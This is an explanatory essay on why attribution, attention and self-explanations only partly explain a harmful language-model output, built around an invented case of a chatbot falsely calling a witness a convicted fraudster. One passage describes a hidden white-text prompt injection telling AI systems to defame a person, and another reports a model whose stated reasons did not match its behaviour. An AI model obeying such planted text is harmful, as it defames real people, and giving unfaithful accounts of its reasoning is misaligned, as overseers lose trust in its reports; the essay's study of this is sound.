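# Why attribution, attention maps and probes do not fully explain a harmful language-model output

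## How a language model produces a statement, and what it means to ask why

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots and the AI summaries at the top of search results run on such models. Most of their output is harmless, but some of it is false and seriously harms real people. When the German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot, the answers described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman preying on widowers, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). Bernklau had been a courts reporter for years, and the crimes were those of people whose trials he had covered. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert booking over a Google summary that he says falsely listed convictions for sexual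 offences, and CKOM reports that he is suing. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) describes Google's fight against a German judgment over summaries that linked two publishers to scams.

People investigating why a model produced a harmful output often use three tools. Input attribution scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. Attention maps show which positions in the text the model drew on. Probes are small classifiers that read a property, such as harmfulness, from the numbers inside the model. Each tool measures something real, but "why did the model say that?" can mean several different questions, and whether a measurement answers it depends on which one is meant. Telling these questions apart requires some knowledge of how a model produces text.

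### From context to next token

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each new token it has a context: the operator's instructions (the system prompt, which users normally don't see), any web pages that a search tool fetched, the conversation, and the model's own answer up to that point. From this context it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

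P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". So a damaging sentence is a chain of small choices, and a single token can carry most of the damage.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list at one position and layer is called an activation. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its result to the activation.

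Attention blocks move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads, and a head working at position i adds up contributions from that position and all earlier ones:

output at i = Σ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W, summed over all positions j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the activation at position j, and W is a grid of numbers, fixed after training, that determines what the head passes along. The attention weight aᵢⱼ is the share that position i takes from position j, and the shares add up to 1. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. Researchers have compared them to a memory in which certain patterns in the activation trigger stored responses. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score for each token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

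The network produces a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and a separate piece of software, the sampler, draws one at random. The chosen token then joins the context for the next step. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) stress this separation between network and sampler in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. Developers and operators can adjust how the sampler draws. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold p.

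The numbers in W, and billions like them, come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust these numbers until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, developers adjust them again, using example answers or ratings of answers, so that the model follows instructions and responds in a certain style. The numbers normally don't change when the model answers a user's question.

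### The case of Anna Berg

In an invented example, a company runs a chatbot with web search, and its system prompt instructs the model to answer in one confident sentence. A user asks who Anna Berg is. The search tool fetches two pages, both reports of a fraud trial in which Berg was a witness and the court convicted someone else.

The answer so far reads "Anna Berg was". The model computes a probability of 0.55 for " a" as the next token, which would lead to "a witness", and 0.30 for " convicted". (The leading space is part of each token.) Other tokens share the remaining 0.15. The sampler draws " convicted". With that token in the context, "of fraud" becomes a very likely continuation, and the user reads that Anna Berg was convicted of fraud.

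Each component in this example worked normally. The search tool found relevant pages, the network gave the truthful token the highest probability, and the sampler drew a token at random from the network's probabilities.

### Four questions in one

Someone who asks why the chatbot produced the sentence could be asking any of the following questions. The answers are hypothetical, like the rest of the case.

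1. Which part of the context mattered? The two trial reports did, above all the words about a conviction near Berg's name. Without the pages, the probability of " convicted" falls from 0.30 to 0.01.
2. Which internal computation produced the 0.30? A handful of attention heads carried information from "convicted" in the reports to the position after "was", and the computation that tied the verdict to the defendant was too weak to cancel it.
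3. Which training made the model compute in this way? Pretraining included a great many crime reports in which "was convicted" follows a name, and fine-tuning rewarded assured answers over hedged ones.
4. Which human decision about deployment let it happen? The operator demanded a single confident sentence, accepted a sampler that lets a 0.30 token through three times in ten, and put no check on claims that a named person had committed a crime.

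All four answers are correct because they describe different parts of the same causal history, but none can replace another. Knowing exactly which attention heads produced the statement doesn't tell an engineer whether the operator should have used a different prompt. Berg's lawyer probably cares most about the operator's decisions, and a developer about the heads or the training. Which answer would satisfy the EU's request for a root cause analysis is a legal question.

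The deployment answer matters even though it seems to lie outside the model, because sampling settings can determine whether the accusation appears. Suppose the probabilities above hold at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares each probability before rescaling, so the odds of " a" against " convicted" rise from about 1.8:1 to about 3.4:1. A top-p threshold of 0.5 would keep only " a", because its probability of 0.55 already passes the threshold. The accusation could then not have appeared at this point, even with the same pages, network and training.

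An attribution method can score the words of the system prompt because they are part of the context. But no measurement on the model can show that someone at the company chose those words and could have chosen others.

### Rather than what?

Even after someone has picked one of the four, the question is incomplete until it names an alternative. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought this point from philosophy to language models. They gave GPT-2, an early model, the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it predicted "barking". An ordinary attribution method pointed to "from", which explains why a verb in "-ing" has to follow but not why the verb was "barking". When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the method pointed to "dog". When they asked why it predicted "barking" instead of "walking",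 the method pointed to "stop".

Their technique scores how much each input word shifts the gap between the actual token and the named alternative, whereas the ordinary technique considers only the actual token. They tested both on sentence pairs in which grammar determines which word matters. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". The contrastive scores generally matched the known evidence better, while the ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. The tests used GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are tiny by today's standards, but the underlying problem doesn't depend on size. Ferrando and colleagues explain that many tokens compete for probability at each step, some of them with the same meaning, and that a single score mixes the evidence for a token's grammar with the evidence for its meaning.

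In Anna Berg's case, the explanation depends on which alternative we compare the output with. The chatbot produced " convicted" rather than " banana" because of English grammar, and " convicted" rather than " acquitted" because the pages report a conviction. Neither answer would interest Berg. She wants to know why the chatbot produced the false continuation, " convicted", rather than the true one, " a". This contrastive question is awkward because the model gave " a" the higher probability.

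### One draw out of many

Seventy per cent of runs would have gone otherwise at this token. It isn't obvious that anything explains the run that didn't.

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel held that a hypothesis can explain an event only if it gives the event a probability above 0.5. Wesley Salmon and Richard Jeffrey disagreed, and Sober sides with them in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, using an example from genetics. If each parent carries one copy of gene variant A and one of variant B, that explains why a child has two copies of A, even though the chance was only 0.25. By this standard, the context and the network can explain why the model produced " convicted", even though the token's probability was only 0.30.

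Sober sets a stricter condition for contrasts. A cause explains why one thing happened rather than another only if it made the first more probable than the second. A coin's bias towards tails does not explain why it landed heads rather than tails. Since " convicted" had a probability of 0.30 and " a" had 0.55, the context and the network together don't explain why the output was " convicted" rather than " a". They do explain why it was " convicted" rather than " acquitted", provided " acquitted" was less probable than " convicted".

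Not everyone accepts the condition. On Christopher Hitchcock's account, a factor is relevant to a contrast if it changes the odds between the two outcomes. The trial reports do change them. Suppose that without the reports " a" would have had probability 0.60 and " convicted" 0.01. Then, among runs that produce either token, about 35% accuse Berg when the reports are present and under 2% when they are absent. Sober replies that being relevant to a contrast is not enough to explain it.

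I̶t̶ seems fair to say that an investigator need not settle this.

Both sides accept the same numbers, so a better question is why " convicted" had a probability of 0.30 rather than 0.01. That has an ordinary explanation in terms of pages, attention heads and training. The question also matters beyond this one output, because about 300 of every thousand users who asked the chatbot the same thing would read the accusation.

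There is one way to explain the single draw completely, which is to include the sampler's randomness among the causes. Chatzi and colleagues do this with a known trick. The sampler adds a random number uₜ, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the t with the largest value of log pₜ + uₜ

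This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. For Berg, log 0.30 is about −1.20 and log 0.55 about −0.60, so " convicted" beats " a" when its random number is larger by more than 0.61. Once the random numbers are known, the outcome is certain and Sober's condition holds. The full answer to "why ' convicted' rather than ' a'?" is then that the random number generator happened to give " convicted" a large enough number, which is true but of little use.

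A court might well also ask whether *this* answer would have been different if the operator had not demanded confidence, and the randomness does matter for that question. Rerunning the chatbot with a milder prompt doesn't answer it, because that only shows how often the milder prompt leads to the accusation over many runs. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction between an intervention and a true counterfactual, which concerns how one observed text would have differed under the same sampling noise.

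As Chatzi and colleagues point out, the probabilities alone do not determine what a particular run would have produced under a different prompt. Suppose the milder prompt gives " a" a probability of 0.70 and " convicted" 0.20. A sampler could lay the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and pick a random point. If " a" comes first on the line and " convicted" second, half of the runs that accused Berg would have produced " a" under the milder prompt. If the order is reversed, only a third would have. With either order, the sampler produces " convicted" in 30% of runs under the original prompt and 20% under the milder one.

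An operator can make the question answerable by keeping records of the noise used in sampling. Without them, an investigator can give only probabilities. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes recording the noise, changing the input, and replaying the draw with the same noise. Chatzi and colleagues found that storing the state of the random number generator at each token adds almost no overhead, but that reusing a single seed is not enough, because the changed text may contain a different number of tokens. The result of a replay applies only to the sampler that actually ran.

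### Correlation, dependence and mechanism

Claims about causes also differ in strength. Suppose an auditor notices that the chatbot falsely accuses people more often when its search returns court reports. This correlation may be misleading. Perhaps such searches mostly concern people who have little else written about them online, and the lack of other material causes the false accusations.

Deleting the two pages and running the model again is a better test. If the probability of " convicted" drops from 0.30 to 0.01, the output depends counterfactually on the pages. Such tests rest on the philosophical theory of interventionism, which Millière and Buckner (2024) set out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. In this theory, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, while everything else stays fixed. Because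 a change in probability is enough, the pages can be a cause of the accusation even though most runs with the same pages don't contain it.

Even if the word "convicted" depends on the pages, we don't yet know how they led to it. The model might have copied the word from them, or they might only have triggered a general association between fraud trials and convictions, learned in pretraining. Deleting the pages removes both effects, so the test can't distinguish them, and a developer would fix them differently. Distinguishing them requires a mechanism: the parts involved, what each part does, and how they combine to lead from the pages to the token. Millière and Buckner warn against substituting a re-description of the output for a mechanism, which they call the Re-description Fallacy. For example, "It just predicts the next token" is true of the accusation, but it would have been equally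 true if the model had written "a witness", so it doesn't explain why the model wrote "convicted" instead.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation reports what the model's computation depended on, while a plausible one sounds right to the person who hears it. An explanation can have one quality without the other, an idea that the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) credits to Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. The thesis warns that a fluent and persuasive explanation may miss the computations that influenced the output.

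Most explanations that circulate after real cases are of the plausible kind. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* suggests that the system confused the accused with the reporter. *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results* reports that the court in the German case against Google determined that the summary had confused the publishers with other companies. These explanations adequately describe how the output departs from the facts, but as accounts of the computation they are guesses made without examining the model. In Berg's case, "The chatbot mixed up the witness and the defendant" would sound just as convincing whether the model had copied a word or relied on a general association.

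If a user asks the chatbot why it called Berg a convict, it will probably produce a sensible paragraph about the court reports. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that this paragraph is the product of another run of next-token prediction, and he proposes calling it an "exoplanation". He also argues that such text cannot, even in theory, reflect the original process if the model has no access to information about that process.

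A model asked to explain an earlier answer may have some access to the computation that produced it, because attention heads draw on activations at earlier positions in the same conversation. There is also evidence that models' explanations of their own answers help predict their behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make binary judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then tried to predict each model's answer in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, and they helped more than explanations by outside models that had given the same answer.

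This result counts against the unqualified claim in Sarkar's title, but it does not show that the explanations are records of the computation. An explanation scores well on the test if it helps predict behaviour on similar inputs, which it can do without describing any internal step. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations also misled every predicting model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and killing four women by swerving. It chose to do nothing and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

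Training may narrow the gap. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to explain themselves can come to describe their own behaviour better than the fixed explanations they learned from. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) requires that a description not only match behaviour but also arise from the process it describes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that requesting an explanation may itself alter the decision, and that one run is weak evidence because the next may differ. In Berg's case, the model could not report the sampler's random numbers however good its introspection became, because they never enter the network.

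A Delaware judge has already faced this problem in the defamation suit *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated an admission of "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google called the admission unreliable. The judge refused to dismiss the case and would not rule out that the system can review its own design and report on it accurately. At that stage, a claim only has to be possible under Delaware law, so the judge did not find that a chatbot can do this. To show that the admission was true, Starbuck would need evidence from outside the chatbot, such as Google's design documents or training records.

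## Attribution: scoring which parts of the input mattered

Input attribution doesn't depend on a chatbot's account of itself. An investigator picks one output, usually a single token, and the method scores the tokens, sentences or retrieved pages in the context. (Researchers also apply the same methods to activations inside the network.)

Every method needs a function f that takes a context and returns one number. For Berg, f can be the probability of " convicted" after the words "Anna Berg was", the logarithm of that probability, or the gap between " convicted" and " a", the contrastive version that Yin and Neubig tested. The scores depend on this choice, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which f produced it.

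### Four formulas

Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes give the standard formulas for attribution. The simplest method, leave-one-out deletion, measures how far f falls when the model is rerun without one part of the input.

score of part i = f(x) − f(x without i)

The score measures how much less likely the token would have been if one part of the whole context x had been missing and the rest had stayed the same. Computing it takes one extra run per part. Removing a part may leave a text unlike anything the model normally reads, so some of the drop in probability may come from the broken text rather than the missing information.

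Gradient times input avoids the reruns. A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it before the first layer, and the gradient measures how quickly f changes when those numbers change slightly.

score of token i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for all input tokens. Each score takes the effect of a very small change and scales it up as if f were linear, which it usually isn't. When the evidence for an output token is already overwhelming, slightly less of it makes almost no difference, so an essential input word can have a gradient close to zero. Researchers call this saturation.

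Integrated gradients reduces the problem by adding up gradients at many points along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input. The investigator chooses the baseline, for example embeddings that are all zero.

score of token i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

The tokens' scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the whole difference in f between the real input and the baseline. This property is called completeness. Bau Lab estimates that the method takes 50 to 300 runs and warns that a different baseline can change the scores dramatically. The points along the line from the baseline to the input don't correspond to real words. The sum is exact only if f changes smoothly. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found that the sum can be quite inaccurate in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through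 only some of its sub-networks, because the model switches sub-networks as the input moves along the line. Keeping the original selection fixed made the error much smaller.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine adding the parts of the context one at a time in a random order, and noting how much each raises f when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

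φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ], summed over all sets S of other parts

Here n is the number of parts and |S| is the number in S. These scores are also complete, meaning they add up to the difference between the full context and an empty one. An exact calculation needs a run for every combination of parts, which is over a million runs for 20 sentences, so in practice people sample combinations. SHAP is a widely used family of such approximations.

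### What attribution does well

Attribution is good at finding which part of the input to investigate. Suppose the chatbot had fetched 20 pages about Berg, and one of them contained a sentence, in white text on a white background, instructing AI systems to call her a convicted fraudster. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A person skimming the pages would miss the sentence, but the model processes it like any other text. If " convicted" has a probability of 0.90 with the sentence and 0.01 without it, and deleting anything else changes nothing, then deleting one sentence at a time will find it in one round. The operator can then block the page. The same procedure also works when all 20 pages are honest and only one of them was decisive.

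Tests with planted words give some idea of how well this works on real models. In *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) presented ConceptX, a family of methods that estimate Shapley-style scores only for content words, not for words such as "the" and "is". To leave a word out of a combination, one version deletes it and another substitutes a neutral word so that the sentence stays grammatical. The model then writes a complete new answer, and f measures how close its meaning is to that of the original. "Found guilty of fraud" would therefore count as nearly the same output as "convicted of fraud", which suits an investigator who cares about the accusation rather than its wording.

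Amara and colleagues wrote 240 instructions that invite stereotyped answers and added "You are a woman." or "You are a man." to each. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over half the cases for each of the three models they tried. TokenSHAP, an earlier method that scores every token, did so in under 10%. The result is encouraging, but nobody knows how often the gender word changed the answer. The gender word scored lower for GPT-4o mini, which Amara and colleagues took as a sign that the model was less biased, but the method could equally have missed some of the word's effect.

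The other test was more practical. It removed the highest-scoring word from each of 1,113 prompts designed to get unsafe answers out of a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The share of prompts that succeeded in getting unsafe answers fell from 46.3% to 24.2%. Removing a random word lowered it only to 38.3%, so the scores did contain information about which word mattered. But asking GPT-4o mini, which had no access to Mistral's computation, to name the responsible word worked slightly better, lowering the share to 23.3%. A good guess about which word looks dangerous is evidently enough to do well on this test, so a good result is weak evidence that any of these scores are faithful.

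Dropping small words can also remove the most important one, such as "not" in a page that says the court did *not* convict Berg. Amara and colleagues observed something similar with film reviews, where TokenSHAP did better on a model that relied on words like "not" and "without".

### Two pages with the same fact

A hidden instruction is an easy case because one part of the context has all the influence. Berg's actual case is harder because the chatbot fetched two reports of the same trial, and either would have been enough. The probability of " convicted" is 0.01 with neither report and 0.30 with one or both.

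Deleting the first report leaves the second, so the probability stays at 0.30 and the first report scores 0. The second report scores 0 for the same reason.

A report's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the reports can be added. Whichever report comes first raises the probability by 0.29, and the other then adds nothing, so each gets (0.29 + 0) / 2 = 0.145.

The gradient methods need a formula that also covers intermediate values. Let a and b be the "amount" of each report in the context, from 0 to 1:

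p = 0.01 + 0.29(a + b − ab)

This gives the right probability in all four real situations. The gradient for the first report is 0.29(1 − b). When both reports are fully present, b is 1 and the gradient is 0, which is complete saturation. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where a and b both equal α, so the first report's score is the integral of 0.29(1 − α) from 0 to 1, or 0.145.

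Two methods therefore give each report a score of 0, and two give each a score of 0.145. The 0 is correct because removing one report would have changed nothing. The 0.145 is also correct, because the reports together raised the probability by 0.29 and neither contributed more than the other. Errors arise when someone misreads what a score measures. An operator who takes 0 to mean "this report played no part" would rule out both reports as causes, although the accusation almost disappears when both are removed. An operator who takes 0.145 to mean "removing this report lowers the probability by 0.145" would remove one and see no change.

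Changing how the reports combine makes the difference clearer. In each row below, the probability is 0.01 with neither report and 0.30 with both.

| How the reports combine | Probability with one report | Deletion, each | Gradient times input, each | Shapley and integrated gradients, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.145 |
| Their effects add up | 0.155 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
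| Both are necessary | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.145 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients are the same in all three rows, so the operator can't use them to determine whether removing one report would help. Deletion scores differ between the rows, but they don't distinguish a redundant report from an irrelevant one, such as a page about the weather, because both score 0. The gradient agrees with deletion here only because of the formula used for p. Adding 0.1·a(1 − a) to p changes none of the four real probabilities, but it changes the first report's gradient in the top row to −0.1, as if the report had made the accusation *less* likely.

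With two reports, it is best to give all four probabilities instead of summarising them in scores. Ten pages have 1,024 combinations, which may be too many to run. Deleting each pair of pages in turn takes only 45 runs and would expose any redundancy between two pages, but it would miss a fact that three pages share.

### Disagreement in practice

People who use these methods often get conflicting explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what counts as disagreement between explanations, used their answers to build measures of it, and analysed how often it occurs. Of those interviewed, 84% said they encountered the problem in their day-to-day work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds that practitioners then have little concrete evidence about which explanation, if any, to trust.

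Attribution methods also disagree when applied to language models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) compared which facts different methods ranked highest when models wrote short biographies from lists of facts. Deletion's top-ranked fact was among the top two for gradient times input only 26% of the time. Deletion agreed much more with LIME, a method that deletes many random combinations of parts and fits a linear formula to the results. LIME's top-ranked fact was among deletion's top two 76% of the time. This is roughly what one would expect if methods disagree because they measure different things, though approximation errors probably contribute.

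*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That may help with a new model, but it doesn't help in Berg's case, because deletion and Shapley values agree there only if the effects of the two reports are additive, and in the model that produced the accusation they aren't. An investigator has to decide which question to answer before choosing a method. Otherwise, an operator with something to hide could run all four methods and publish the most convenient result.

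### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that two of the mathematical axioms satisfied by Shapley values and integrated gradients cause problems when these methods are used for one common purpose. Many users consider the methods more reliable because they satisfy such axioms.

The purpose is to find out whether a model's output would rise, fall or stay the same if a given feature of a particular input changed a little. The axioms are completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of the individual features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

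Suppose a loan model's output depends only on income. It gives an approval probability of 0.20 at the baseline, an income of zero, and 0.60 to an applicant who earns 50,000. Completeness then requires the score for income to be 0.40. The applicant can't tell from this score whether earning slightly more would help, because the probability might still be rising at 50,000, might have levelled off at 30,000, or might have peaked at 45,000 and started falling. The score can also change when the model's outputs near 50,000 stay the same. Raising the probability at zero from 0.20 to 0.80, for example, would change the score to −0.20.

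Linearity extends this trick to models with many features, since a feature that acts alone must keep the score it would have had on its own. Bilodeau and colleagues use it to show that for any local behaviour and any score, a fairly simple model exists that has both. Two models can therefore differ in exactly the respect the user cares about and receive the same score. The theorem states the consequence as a limit on every rule that chooses between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling", from the score alone:

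specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability that the rule accepts "rising" when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the rule rejects "rising" when "falling" is true. Each is measured on the model where it is lowest. No rule can achieve a higher sum of the two than a coin toss, which scores 0.5 on each, so a rule that reaches 0.9 on one can't exceed 0.1 on the other.

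This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. They proved that for a very simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a random a, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time under certain conditions. They also trained small networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

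The theorem doesn't apply to direct queries, because they don't compress the model into one number per feature. To find out what f does near x, one can compute f near x. Suppose f never changes faster than some known rate L, and the question is whether it changes by at least ε within a distance δ. After n random queries, the chance of missing such a change is at most (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, and there are no false alarms. This can take many queries. In an example with ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues needed about 20,000 to detect over 90% of the changes that mattered. For a chatbot, the useful queries are often few and obvious, such as running the model again without the page or with a softer system prompt.

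The theorem covers only some attribution methods, so it doesn't prove that attribution is worthless. It doesn't apply to deletion or to plain gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are reliable for small enough changes. It also doesn't apply to linear models, and someone who knew more about how a language model is built might be able to rule out the cases that cause trouble. The theorem concerns features that can take a range of values, such as an income or, arguably, a position in a text that any of thousands of tokens could fill. It doesn't cover a page that is either present or absent, because such a feature has only two values. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the identical Shapley values in the table above, which arise because one page's effect depends on whether the other page is there.

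### When the model's own words get the credit

So far the output being explained has been " convicted". An investigator could equally ask about " fraud", two tokens later, since it names the crime. By then the context includes "Anna Berg was convicted of", and an attribution method will probably give its highest score to " convicted", which the model itself wrote. This is correct as an explanation of the next token, because little else makes " fraud" so likely. But someone who reads the scores as showing where the accusation came from will conclude that the trial reports hardly mattered.

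Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. In his example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When every earlier token can receive a score, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est". When the French words stay in the context but can't receive a score, the credit goes to "black". In an experiment with 120 factual questions, a small open model's own words received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes scores should state the quantity that f measures, what stays fixed, which output the scores explain, how the model generates text, and which parts are eligible for a score.

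Excluding the model's own words is a crude remedy because it discards any influence that passed through them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method that traces this influence back to the prompt. CAGE scores how much each generated token was influenced by every token before it, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path back to the prompt and adds up the results. Suppose " fraud" gets 0.7 from " convicted" and 0.3 directly from the reports, and " convicted" gets 0.8 from the reports and 0.2 from the system prompt. The reports' total share of " fraud" is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. The system prompt's share is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, which a method that counts only direct influence would miss.

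Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, using tasks that require several steps of reasoning. CAGE improved faithfulness by up to 40% on average. They acknowledge that influence doesn't travel through a transformer in fixed proportions and that the graph is an abstraction of the process. Setting negative scores to zero seems the most serious simplification for a case like Berg's. A line in the reports that calls her a witness should lower the probability of " convicted", and part of what went wrong is that it did so only weakly. CAGE would show no influence from that line. Its path from the reports through " convicted" to " fraud" also doesn't show that the sampler chose " convicted" when the odds were seven to three against it.

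In long conversations, the false claim may have entered many turns earlier. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes a method that uses attention weights to trace a statement back through the assistant's earlier turns until it reaches outside material, such as a user's message. This worked better than scoring the whole conversation in one step. In the main experiments, however, the model computing the scores had not written the conversations, so the scores might describe how one model reads a text and not how another wrote it. Any outside investigator will face the same problem. When the researchers replayed some conversations with the scoring model as the author, tracing backwards still worked better in all four comparisons. This supports the general approach, but it doesn't show that an open model's scores are right about a transcript from someone else's chatbot.

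### Newer scores

Berg's lawyer would probably have access only to the chatbot's answers, not to its network. Rezaee and colleagues designed their method for this situation. They collect many prompts and answers from the chatbot and train a small network to recognise which answers belong to which prompts. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that best match a given sentence of the answer. Training takes about 20,000 queries to the chatbot. After that, the method needs no queries to analyse a new prompt, whereas LIME needs about 1,000 for each one.

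To test the selections, Rezaee and colleagues gave the chatbot only the selected sentences, then only the remaining ones, and measured how well each new answer supported the original claim. With Llama 3.1 the scores were 0.62 and 0.51. The difference of 0.11 is better than the −0.24 for random selections and slightly worse than LIME's 0.13, but it is small enough that the chatbot still supported the claim almost as well without the supposedly influential sentences. The researchers describe their method as observational, not causal. It may also mislead someone investigating a single false accusation, because the small networks learn which sentences usually go with which answers, and the chatbot may have done something unusual in that case.

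Another group tackled the unnatural text that deletion leaves behind. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the position of the token but treat its identity as unknown:

score of token i = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

The method computes the lower probability by trying every token in the vocabulary at position i and weighting each by how well it fits the surrounding text. This requires no baseline or settings, but it takes a great deal of computing. In tests with seven prompts and small models, the method did better than five established ones in most cases, or came close. Negative scores were also useful. One model gave a muddled answer to a question introduced by the word "Passage", and part of that word had a negative score, meaning that other tokens would have made the muddled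 answer more likely. The model's top replacement suggested the word "Sentence", and the model answered coherently when the prompt used that word instead.

In Berg's case, the method would have the same problem as deletion, because the two reports contain the same information. If the word "convicted" in one report is unknown, the other report makes it easy to guess, so the score is close to zero. Shilpika and colleagues' score concerns only the probabilities of texts, and they make no claim about how the model reaches its decision.

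Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, address redundancy directly. Their score, RISE, measures what each part of the context reveals about the output that the other parts don't:

RISE of part i = Δᵢ / (sum of all Δⱼ), where Δᵢ = I(part i; output | all other parts)

I stands for conditional mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another when a third is already known. RISE accounts for the fact that repeating an instruction five times doesn't make it five times as important. The RISE paper gives the example of a traveller who gets the same directions from two people and conflicting ones from a third. According to the paper, a good explanation should mainly credit the first person and give almost no credit to the second.

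The formula doesn't do this. It treats the two people alike, and Sengupta and colleagues prove that exact duplicates both get zero. If Berg's two reports count as copies of the same fact, RISE gives each of them zero, as deletion did. In a test on 30 examples with GPT-2, RISE and deletion had identical results on both reported measures. In another test, on 20 examples, attention weights split credit between duplicates less than RISE did (0.29 against 0.50, where lower is better), although Sengupta and colleagues report stronger suppression for RISE. Another difficulty is that mutual information averages over many possible contexts, so the score for one conversation depends on which other conversations the investigator includes.

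Sengupta and colleagues do identify a real drawback of deletion. In one of their examples, deletion gave 92% of the credit to the user's question, because almost any answer becomes unlikely once the question is removed. Deleting "Who is Anna Berg?" would probably prevent the accusation too, without teaching us anything.

### From a high score to a reason

Suppose an investigator computes each input sentence's Shapley value for " convicted", and the highest belongs to "The court convicted him of fraud", from one of the two reports. To conclude that this sentence is why the chatbot accused Berg, the investigator needs several further premises, some of which are much easier to establish than others.

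An attribution score must depend on what the network learned, and some methods fail this requirement. Bau Lab describes a check by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and computed the attributions again. Guided backpropagation, a method for highlighting parts of images, produced similar pictures for both networks. Plain gradients and integrated gradients passed the check. Shapley values come from running the model itself, so they meet the requirement here.

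The score must also be specific to the accusation, not to legal vocabulary in general. Scoring the gap between " convicted" and " a" achieves this.

The next premise is that the accusation depended on the sentence. A high Shapley value doesn't establish this, but rerunning the model with the sentence replaced can test it. A harmless replacement such as "The court adjourned at noon" is better than a gap. In Berg's case the probability stays at 0.30 because the other report is still there. The premise is therefore false, even though the score is correct. The accusation depended on at least one of the two reports being present.

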